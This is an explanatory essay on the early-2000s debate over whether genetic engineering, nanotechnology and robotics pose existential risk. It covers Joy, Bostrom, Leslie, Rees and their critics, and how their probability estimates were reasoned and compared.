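# Is existential risk from advanced technology real? The debate of the early 2000s and how its evidence was weighed

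## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In the spring of 2000, engineers, scientists and journalists in the United States began to argue in public about whether technologies then under development could wipe out the human species. They were responding to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics could lead to human extinction, mainly because their products might copy themselves and a small group, or even one person, might be able to misuse them. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

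Newspapers reported the warning before most people could have read it. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, covered it in the *Washington Post* on 12 March, and Markoff (2000) followed on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale. Markoff's report included a rebuttal from Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. By 5 April Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, was describing a sceptical Silicon Valley. On 13 April Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, argued that Joy had ignored society, since governments, courts, protesters and customers all slow technologies down and redirect them. But Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, called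 Joy's article extraordinary in a letter that *Wired* printed.

The two sides agreed on a good deal. Brown and Duguid accepted that computer simulations had shown molecular machines to be feasible in theory, but denied that anyone had a detailed route from the simulations to a working system. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, told Chaudhry that people would indeed turn into robots, and that this was desirable. The two sides disagreed about how to reason from designs, trends and partial results to a catastrophe that nobody has observed, and to some extent about what would count as a catastrophe.

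### What counts as an existential risk

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its usual definition. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member would be harmed. A harm is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. The examples in this grid are his.

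| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

A disaster can kill millions of people and still fall outside the upper right cell. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as global endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan from the cell, since it might be terminal for the cities under attack but would not permanently thwart humanity's prospects. He wrote that even the two world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples" on the scale of the whole species.

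Some readers found this repellent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and objects that planetary-scale disasters are put in a lesser class. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, noting that an endurable risk may still be very serious and quite unacceptable. But this only partly answers it, because he later argued in the same paper that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. A reader can use his category to identify permanent harm without accepting that ranking.

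The part of the definition about potential is harder to apply than the part about annihilation. Humanity might survive the collapse of civilisation but never recover, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. Bostrom counted that as an existential disaster, along with a permanent halt to technological progress, for instance under a stable and misguided world government. A total and lasting relinquishment could therefore qualify too, although Joy asked for something much narrower.

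Joy and Bostrom also differed about machine successors. Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human, and he counted a society of radically enhanced beings as part of the potential that a catastrophe would destroy. Joy thought that people who moved their minds into machines would probably cease to be human in any sense he could understand. The two men could therefore agree on how likely a future was and still disagree about whether it would be a disaster or a success.

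### What it means to call a danger real

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom nevertheless held that there was a risk at the time, and his view depends on separating two meanings of probability.

Objective probability is the chance of an event given how the world is. The objective probability that the atmosphere would ignite was zero all along. Subjective probability is a degree of belief given what a person knows at the time. A card lying face down either is the ace of spades or is not, but someone who has not looked should put the chance at 1 in 52 and bet accordingly. The physicists were in the same position before they ruled out ignition. Bostrom held that people must base their decisions on subjective probability, using the best estimate their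 present knowledge allows.

On this view, a later proof that a danger was impossible does not show that the earlier worry was foolish. But someone who calls a danger "real" in the subjective sense is claiming very little. Almost any mechanism that nobody has ruled out gets a probability above zero, and Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may be living. A sceptic can agree with Joy that the risk exists and still put it at one in a billion. The useful disagreement is about how large the probability is and whether anyone has good grounds for stating one.

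Subjective probabilities need not be arbitrary. A common way to measure them is to ask what odds a person would accept in a bet, but Bostrom pointed out in a note that betting on human extinction would be foolish, since the winner could never collect. Forecasters therefore have to constrain their estimates in some other way.

### Starting estimates and evidence

The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Base rates are easiest to use for asteroids. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance in any one century about 1 in 5,000. The chance of extinction is lower, because he thought extinction would probably take a body 3 to 10 km across.

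With a new technology, it is much less clear what "the same kind" means. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, told Chaudhry that the existing market had worked pretty well so far and had raised no major concerns. Brown and Duguid recalled Thomas Malthus, who predicted that society would starve itself, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush it. A forecaster who counts all past technologies, or all past prophecies of doom, finds no case of human extinction. Joy rejected the comparison, arguing that the older record is a poor guide to the new dangers because a bomb explodes only once, while one self-copying machine can become many. Neither choice of comparison is plainly correct. The general record deserves some weight, but it included little experience with the self-copying that Joy feared.

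Evidence then moves the starting estimate, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader gives a danger a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then learns of evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3 in 102, or about 3%.

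Counting cases shows why the answer stays so low. Imagine 10,000 alleged dangers, of which 100 are real and 9,900 are not. If the evidence appears for 60% of the real dangers and 20% of the false ones, it appears for 60 real dangers and 1,980 false ones. A reader who sees the evidence is still probably looking at a false alarm, because so many more of the alleged dangers were false. Someone who started with a probability of 0.001% would end near 0.003% on the same evidence, so two people can agree about every new finding and still assign very different probabilities to the danger.

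Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false should change nobody's mind, however vivid it is. This principle underlies Myhrvold's remark. If frightened people issue warnings about every new technology, a listener learns almost nothing from one more warning. But Markoff noticed that earlier warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy had helped to build the industry. People rarely speak against their own trade without a reason, so his warning might deserve more weight than a lifelong opponent's. It might not deserve much more, because Joy said he came to the subject as a generalist.

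Joy also described a change of mind that makes a good test of Bayes' rule. Some years after he first read about nanotechnology, conversations with physicists convinced him that it might not work, or not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical, and Joy radically revised his opinion of nanotechnology. Under Bayes' rule, that news was evidence for self-copying molecular machines only to the extent that it was likelier if such machines are possible than if they are not. A molecule can work as a switch without being able to build anything, so the news may have been about equally likely either way.

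What people should do about a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them meant an expected loss of six million lives. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but added that the subject would merit very serious attention even at about 1%, because so much was at stake. Counting future generations makes the loss larger, by an amount that depends on how heavily one discounts their welfare.

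The result depends heavily on the assumed probability, though. If the probability is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss drops from six million lives to six. Nobody in the debate had measured the probability of extinction well enough to rule out either figure.

### Why the usual evidence is missing

Insurers price the risk of car accidents by counting past ones. People also learned from experience to manage epidemics, poisonous foods and industrial accidents, as Bostrom observed. After the harm occurred, survivors studied it and changed their behaviour. Bostrom's examples included the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal. Those events were terrible, but they left people able to investigate them.

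Human extinction has no past cases to count, and nobody would survive a fatal error to learn from it. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work here, and that people would have to anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it before anyone had demonstrated it. He also suspected that human fear, shaped by smaller and more familiar disasters, was a poor guide to the size of this one.

The lack of past cases isn't straightforwardly reassuring either. The Alignment Forum's *existential risk* entry points out that, given that humanity exists now, the probability of finding such a catastrophe in its past is zero, however high the risk may be.

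Milder versions of a disaster can sometimes substitute for the missing cases. Small meteors hit Earth often enough to help astronomers estimate how often large ones do. Bostrom conceded that most of the serious risks have no such precedent, and for those the debaters had to divide the catastrophe into steps and assess each one. For gray goo, the scenario in which self-copying molecular machines consume the biosphere, they had to ask whether anyone could build such a machine, whether it could find energy and raw materials outdoors, and whether defenders would have time to stop it. Designs on paper, laboratory results and calculations can help answer these questions even though nobody has seen the whole sequence.

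In what Bostrom called the direct way of estimating, a forecaster lists the specific routes to disaster, gives each a probability, and subtracts the total from one to get the chance of avoiding disaster. Unlike a general feeling of alarm or calm, this method makes the assumptions visible, but it leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Bostrom addressed this by adding an entry for "something unforeseen", though a forecaster has even less basis for choosing that probability.

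### The debate from 1996 to 2008

Philosophers had taken up the subject before Joy did. In 1996 John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on the science and ethics of human extinction, and Joy took from it the estimate that the risk was at least 30%. Joy's essay and the replies followed in March and April 2000. In April 2001 Bostrom presented an early version of his paper at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had founded to prepare society for advanced technologies. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in 2002. Bostrom thanked Leslie and Joy in it, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

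The British astronomer Martin Rees brought the argument to general readers in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, which his American publisher retitled *Our Final Hour*. In 2004 Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, in which he applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters of this kind. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković then edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), a collection by specialists in separate hazards. They chose a wider subject than Bostrom's 2002 definition, including disasters that humanity would survive.

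## The case that the danger is real

Joy's worry began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and his own work on microprocessors had shown him how fast computers were improving. He came to expect that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also read Moravec's prediction that in a completely free market robot industries would outbid people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. When Joy raised these worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but this answer left Joy uneasy.

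### Joy's argument step by step

Much of the essay is memoir and history, but the central argument has six steps.

1. Robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines will be able to copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can keep growing.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to make them, without rare raw materials or large plants.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction that only states could cause before.
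4. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, and nobody profits from publicising the dangers.
5. Engineers overestimate their ability to design things that work as intended.
6. People should therefore give up the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

The claims about copying, knowledge, commerce and engineers are empirical, and the evidence for them in 2000 was uneven. Anyone could check the claim about commerce. Joy noted that US regulators had already approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. He based the claim about engineers on his own career, much of which he had spent trying to make software reliable. Organisms already copied themselves, but robots and molecular machines that could do so were hypothetical. The claim that knowledge would be enough was a forecast. Joy observed that twentieth-century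 biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities, even though germs copy themselves. His argument therefore depended on genetic engineering making such weapons much easier to produce.

The danger depends mostly on two premises, that the weapons can copy themselves and that building them doesn't require a large plant. Without self-copying, a lone attacker's weapon does its damage only once. If building the weapon still takes a large plant, only a few governments can do it, as with nuclear weapons. Joy's premises about commerce and engineers give reasons to doubt that someone will call a halt or that the designers will build in safeguards that work.

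The number of people who could cause a disaster matters a great deal. Rees, in an essay he wrote when his book came out in 2003, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". Suppose that a million people can each trigger a catastrophe, that each has a 1 in a million chance of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them does it within the year is

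1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. If only ten governments had the same power and the same small chance of using it, the figure would be about 1 in 100,000. These inputs are invented, but they show why Joy and Rees worried about access more than about anyone's wickedness. They also show what the argument takes for granted, namely that the weapon works, that nobody can stop it, and that a million people really can get hold of one.

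Joy's argument was also stronger for mass destruction than for extinction. He said that his main concern about genetic engineering was a "White Plague", after a novel in which a bereaved biologist releases a disease that kills widely but selectively. A disease like that leaves survivors. To argue that everyone could die, Joy relied mainly on gray goo and on robots that might replace humanity, which were the technologies furthest from existing in 2000.

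### From the danger to relinquishment

Even if every empirical premise is true, it does not follow that anyone should give anything up. Joy reached relinquishment by eliminating the alternatives, so his argument is only as strong as his list of them, which was short. Some people proposed moving into space, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind, and whether the same troubles might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and he thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

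His argument also depended on a value judgement. He accepted that these technologies might cure most diseases and extend human life, and he called knowledge good. But he argued that if unlimited research puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, people should reconsider even their belief in open inquiry. Someone who agreed with him on all the facts could still think the cures were worth the risk.

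Joy's best evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 later built on. But he conceded that the military and commercial uses of the new technologies are hard to separate. Inspectors would have to monitor private industry on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and to report violations, even if they suffered seriously for it.

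This part of the essay is in tension with the rest, because the premises that make the danger worse also make the remedy harder to enforce. If knowledge is enough to build the weapon, inspectors have no large plant to look for, and if profits drive the research, companies and countries have a strong reason to continue it. Within months, Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, gave a sympathetic account of the warning but found that Joy offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment itself.

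Bostrom shared much of Joy's picture of the technology but rejected a general ban. In the journal version of his paper, he described protection from existential risk as a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets may supply too little. That is a better reason to distrust commerce than Joy's remark about publicity. But Bostrom also thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, would come before new germ weapons. He called this differential technological development. Joy had left this option out of his process of elimination.

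### Bostrom's four classes of disaster

Joy wrote mostly about sudden destruction, but Bostrom's definition also covers lost potential, so he needed a wider classification. That classification depends on the word "posthumanity", his name for the society of enhanced beings that people might one day become.

- A bang is the fairly sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth, by accident or by intent. Nuclear war might cause one.
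- A crunch permanently stops people from reaching posthumanity, although human life continues. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would be one.
- A shriek brings about posthumanity in a form that realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. A human mind copied into a computer might, for example, improve itself, take power and impose its own preferences on everyone.
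- A whimper is a slow decline after posthumanity has arrived. Competition might gradually eliminate everyone who spends resources on play or on anything else unproductive, until nothing of value remains.

Only a bang necessarily matches what most people mean by the end of the world. The classification also depends partly on values. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable.

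He listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and engineered disease fifth. On engineered disease, he cited the recent accidental creation of a lethal mousepox virus. Gray goo by accident came sixth, because designers could take precautions against it. Asteroids were tenth and runaway global warming last. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs, and thought shrieks had a substantial probability.

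Bostrom placed the end of a simulation third on this list, above an engineered plague, because of an argument of his own that he thought nobody had yet refuted. Most readers in 2002 would not have ranked it above a plague. The ranking therefore partly reflects which arguments one philosopher found convincing, and he gave no percentages for the individual entries.

### Two ways of reaching a total

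Bostrom's direct method requires adding up the probabilities of separate routes to disaster. The total is correct only if the routes exclude one another, for instance if each number is the chance that a particular disaster is the one that ends human history. If the hazards are independent, the total is too high. Five independent hazards of 10% each add up to 50%, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

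Finding the inputs is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Bostrom wanted to know how much harder it is to design a reliable defence against molecular machines than to design one destructive machine that can survive outdoors. He also wanted to know how long governments could keep the technology under strict control, and whether superintelligence would come first. He admitted that people could only guess at the answers.

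Bostrom's indirect method looks for general facts that limit what anyone can reasonably expect, instead of guessing about particular machines. For example, astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. If many planets produced civilisations that spread visibly through space, someone should have noticed one. So at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this the Great Filter. It may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of the first self-copying molecules, or ahead, if nearly every civilisation destroys itself soon after inventing powerful technology. Bostrom thought existing knowledge of evolution fitted a filter in the past well enough that people could learn little from the argument. He added that traces of independently evolved life on another planet would be very bad news, since they would suggest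 that the early steps were easy.

Bostrom had more confidence in his simulation argument. If advanced civilisations commonly ran large numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours would be simulated. Anyone who is sure they don't live in a simulation must therefore believe either that civilisations almost never become that advanced, or that almost none of the advanced ones run many such simulations. He called this conclusion pessimistic because it rules out a number of happy futures. But it does not predict extinction, because advanced civilisations might have other interests.

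He drew less support from the remaining indirect considerations. He warned against treating humanity's survival so far as evidence of safety. He rejected applying the Doomsday argument, which infers an early end from our place in the order of human births. He suspected that people judge scenarios by whether they would make a good film, and so neglect a sudden, pointless extinction, but he found the research on how people estimate risk ambiguous.

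He concluded that the probability of disaster was at least 25% and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his "subjective opinion", gave no date by which the disaster would happen, and said he had no room to elaborate. Readers cannot see how he got from his arguments to the number. By his own account, the Great Filter and the psychological considerations do not clearly support a higher or lower estimate, so the number must rest mainly on the simulation argument and his unpublished guesses about specific technologies.

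A probability of 1% would have been enough for him to reach the same practical conclusion, so a critic who cuts his estimate by a factor of 25 has not given him a reason to stop worrying. The critic would have to show that the probability is far smaller still, or that nothing useful can be done about the danger.

### Leslie and Rees

Shortly before his book appeared, Leslie (1996) set out his own reasoning in *The end is nigh*. He surveyed dangers including nuclear war, engineered disease, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway warming, accidents in particle physics and the replacement of people by computers, and from these he estimated a 5% risk of extinction within five centuries. He then applied the Doomsday argument and raised the figure to 40%. By Bayes' rule, this shift in the odds from 1:19 to 2:3 means he treated the argument as evidence about thirteen times likelier if extinction is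 near than if it is not. Most of his 40% therefore came from this disputed argument about our place in history rather than from the hazards he had described.

The book expressed the same general view more gently. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education by the Stanford electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, quoted Leslie as inclined to put the chance of surviving the next five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Joy's essay took its "at least 30 percent" from this estimate but left out the five centuries. The omission matters because, if the risk were the same in every century, 30% over five centuries would be about 7% per century, and Leslie's starting figure of 5% would be about 1%.

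Bracewell complained that after so much talk of risk assessment, Leslie had merely reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total could not exceed 100%. Bracewell answered that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death by working year by year. He was right about the method, but actuaries start from records of deaths. For most of Leslie's dangers, the calculation would only have combined several guesses into a single guess that looked more precise.

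In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of Rees's book, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted him as putting the odds at "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation would survive the century. Tickell doubted this and said he had more faith in human ingenuity. Rees explained in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

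His argument centred on small groups and individuals. He argued that millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks well before anyone could end the world. Repeated attacks, and the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next one, might wear society down until it regressed. He also thought the world had already been lucky once. Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, recalled that President Kennedy had put the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis somewhere between one in three and even. If one crisis was that dangerous, a century with many more potential culprits could plausibly bring something comparable. This makes his even odds understandable, but they are still not a measurement. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* called them "pretty much guesswork" because of the nature of the dangers, though the reviewer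 did not find that reassuring.

### What the early numbers measured

Readers often saw these figures side by side, as if several experts had answered the same question. Joy, for example, put Leslie's estimate next to Kurzweil's remark that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through".

| Who | Stated number | What it measures | Horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's book, as quoted in Times Higher Education | At least 30% risk | Human extinction | Five centuries | What he felt "inclined to say" after surveying the dangers |
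| Leslie, in his 1996 essay | 5%, raised to 40% | Human extinction | Five centuries | A guess, adjusted by the Doomsday argument |
| Bostrom | At least 25% risk | Any existential disaster, including ones that people survive | None stated | Subjective opinion, after direct and indirect arguments |
| Rees, as quoted by Tickell | Survival odds no better than even | Survival of present civilisation | To the end of this century | Personal judgement |
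| Kurzweil, as quoted by Joy | Survival odds better than even | "Making it through" | None stated | Judgement of a self-described optimist |

These numbers hardly conflict. Kurzweil's remark is consistent with any risk below 50%, so even he, the optimist of the group, could have accepted Leslie's 30% and Bostrom's 25%. Rees's figure is the highest but concerns a lesser disaster. If Leslie's 30% is spread evenly over time, it gives about 7% for the century Rees had in mind, and both could be right if about one such disaster in seven led to extinction. The table doesn't show who was more pessimistic about any single hazard.

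The estimates are not independent either. Joy took his from Leslie, whose book Bostrom called excellent and cited repeatedly. People who have read the same books and talked to one another may well agree for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Each estimate also rests on someone's overall impression. A well-informed impression may be the best anyone can do, so the estimates are not worthless, but the difference between 25% and 30% is meaningless.

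Publishers made the claims stronger. The description of Leslie's *The End of the World* asked whether we are in imminent danger of extinction and answered "Yes, we probably are", although Leslie gave humanity a 70% chance of lasting five hundred years. The American publisher's description of Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave humanity a 50/50 chance of surviving the century, whereas Rees's own estimate was for civilisation. Rees had wanted a question mark after the British title, *Our Final Century*, but the publisher deleted it.

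### What the proponents conceded

Joy and Rees themselves were more careful. Joy wrote that whether people would survive these technologies was "not yet decided", and that he was still searching for better answers. Rees doubted that the world of a million doomsday buttons could ever come about. He compared it to a very high house of cards, which would fall long before anyone finished building it. In 2014, he repeated that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out.

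Leslie called his original 5% a "guesstimate", though not an arbitrary one. He admitted that physicists expected any quark matter from an accelerator to repel ordinary matter, which would make the disaster he described impossible. He thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away, while Joy expected the crucial breakthrough in molecular machines within twenty years. Leslie also granted, in a passage that Joy reprinted in a footnote, that the Doomsday argument can only revise an estimate that somebody already holds. By the end of the decade he sounded more hopeful than his 40% would suggest. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) reviewed the dangers again and concluded that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries.

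Bostrom allowed that responsible thinkers could still hold a fairly broad range of estimates. He wrote that he had ranked the bangs "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions".

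## The case that the danger is exaggerated or manageable

Some of Joy's critics held that nobody had shown the danger to be plausible, while others accepted the danger but expected people to keep it under control. These claims call for different evidence. The chemist Richard Smalley, for example, tried to prove that self-copying molecular machines cannot work. Such a proof would answer Joy on gray goo, but it would not support the claim that people could defend themselves against machines that did work.

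Kurzweil was clearly among those who accepted the danger. His predictions had started Joy worrying, yet people often cast him as the optimist who would correct Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that in public discussions he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were not feasible. Brown and Duguid are harder to place because their April 2000 reply contained arguments of both kinds.

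### Tunnel vision and the household reactor

Brown and Duguid began with a failed forecast. In the 1950s, when engineers had barely begun to design industrial nuclear generators, futurists predicted a small nuclear plant in every home. Enthusiasts expected power monopolies and cities to disappear, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Brown and Duguid thought both groups had "tunnel vision" because they considered the technology but not the people who would have to live with it. Protesters, regulators, worried scientists, arms-control treaties and the neighbours of the reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drastically slowed the development of nuclear power.

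In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) traced the idea back to 1940. That year, the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium-235 would heat and light the home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the car. He admitted that nobody had yet worked this out, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the United States ended up with about 100.

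The forecasters were wrong by a factor of forty, which is a good reason to distrust people who extrapolate from laboratory results to the whole of society. But although household reactors never arrived, both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry by 1955, as Joy's *Wired* essay recounted. The pressures that held back reactors did much less to hold back weapons, which governments developed largely in secret and did not have to sell. A reactor is also big and expensive, needs a licence, and has people living nearby who may object. Joy was worried about things that a few people could make without these constraints.

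Public opposition may not restrain self-copying machines as it did nuclear reactors. People turned against reactors partly because some had failed, and those failures left plenty of people alive to protest. If the first serious accident with a self-copying machine killed everyone, nobody would be left to oppose the technology.

Genetically modified crops were a more recent and in some ways better example. Brown and Duguid wrote that barely a year earlier the technology had seemed unstoppable. Since then, protesters had challenged Cargill's patents, consumers had boycotted modified foods, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. By 2001 they could add StarLink, a modified corn that had turned up in grain where buyers did not want it. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, and dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

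This is real evidence against Joy's premise that commerce pushes the dangers aside, since a company that lost hundreds of millions in this way had a strong commercial reason to be careful next time. That reason does not apply to a person who has nothing to sell. StarLink also gives Joy some support, because a living product got into places where it did not belong and firms then had trouble keeping it out of the grain supply. And the resistance did not last in the form Brown and Duguid described. They quoted a supporter of the technology who, also extrapolating from a trend, in this case a downward one, had told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead, but over the next two decades farmers planted far more modified crops.

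### Counting from three to a million

Brown and Duguid argued that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps along a path as trivial once somebody has taken the first. They identified three enormous leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a White Plague, from computer simulations of molecular machines to real machines out of control, and from self-copying peptides to a species of robots.

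The complaint about peptides is fair. Joy had cited a report in *Nature* of a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own production. He took this as a hint that self-copying might be more common in nature than people had thought, and so harder to control. Even if that is right, a molecule that helps to assemble itself from prepared ingredients is very far from a robot that can find its own ingredients. Brown and Duguid thought the worry about robots was premature in any case.

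Skipped steps matter because probabilities multiply. Suppose a disaster requires ten developments, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster who finds every step likely but doesn't multiply the probabilities will be far too confident that the disaster will happen.

However, the three leaps lie on separate routes to disaster rather than in a single chain, and Joy needed only one route to be open. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each leap had a 1 in 10 chance and the three were independent. The chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A critic therefore has to show that every route is closed or very improbable before the total becomes small. A critic can also cheat in the opposite direction from the futurist, by dividing a route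 into so many steps that the product of their probabilities is bound to look tiny.

Joy had partly answered this in his original essay, where he pointed out that the last step in proving a technology need not be as large and hard as it had been in the Manhattan Project. A breakthrough to uncontrolled self-copying might come suddenly, as the news of the first cloned mammal had. Brown and Duguid helped his case in 2001 when they observed that people have rarely predicted the explosive growth of digital technologies that really did take off, such as the World Wide Web after the release of the browser Mosaic. So forecasters announce booms that never come and also miss ones that do. That record is a reason to treat any estimate as uncertain, but it doesn't favour a low estimate over a high one.

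Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had known Drexler since graduate school, had once been depressed for months about gray goo. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) explained what had changed his mind. When people in Silicon Valley began to think seriously about gray goo, they found it harder to design than they had imagined. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-copying machine half a century earlier, and nobody had built one. How strongly this failure supports his case depends on how hard people had tried. Toth-Fejel admitted that some scholars thought the job too simple to be worth doing, though he said that experts at robotics laboratories seemed to agree it was very difficult. He dismissed extinction but still expected terrible things, predicting that humanity would muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

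Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, was blunter. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reprinted parts of his answer from *Technology Review*, including the words "I don't buy it". He argued that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone start copying themselves. He also doubted that anyone could decide which technologies to forgo. He reasoned that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance, so they could not judge an invention in advance.

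This is a reasonable objection to a detailed programme of relinquishment. It is a weaker reason for calm, because unpredictable consequences may also be severe. Extinction is also easier to judge than the car, since nobody needs to weigh a century of harms and benefits to know that it would be bad.

### Prophecies that prevent themselves

Brown and Duguid ended their reply with Malthus and Wells. They thought both men had wrongly assumed that society and technology develop separately, but that by sounding the alarm, the two had "helped prevent the very future they were so certain would come about". Brown and Duguid called such warnings self-unfulfilling prophecies and counted Joy's among them. They also thought that planned, collective action had headed off the Y2K problem, the risk that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000.

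This view of failed prophets is kinder than Myhrvold's, and it makes it harder to take reassurance from their failures. If a prophecy can fail because people heeded it, its failure does not show that the warning was groundless.

| | People act on the warning | People ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Usually no disaster | Disaster, unless they are lucky |
| The danger is not real | No disaster | No disaster |

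Someone who sees only that nothing happened cannot tell whether the danger was unreal or was averted. Suppose 20 of 100 past warnings concerned real dangers, and people averted 19 of the 20. The historical record would then contain 100 warnings and one disaster. A reader who concluded that only 1% of the warnings were justified would be wrong by a factor of twenty.

That reader would still be right that disaster followed only 1% of the warnings. This remains a sensible starting estimate for the next warning, as long as people respond as well as they did before. If they stop listening because of the record, the figure rises towards 20%. A record of failed prophecies can therefore support confidence in society's response, but not the view that no response is necessary.

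This reasoning can easily be abused to excuse every prophet who was ever wrong. Using it honestly requires separate evidence that the warning changed what people did and that the change prevented the harm. Brown and Duguid offered no such evidence for Malthus. Farmers had good reasons to grow more food whether or not they had read him, and showing that his book made a difference would take some historical work. The link is easier to check for Y2K. Programmers can point to faulty dates they repaired, and a researcher could compare organisations that made the repairs with ones that did not.

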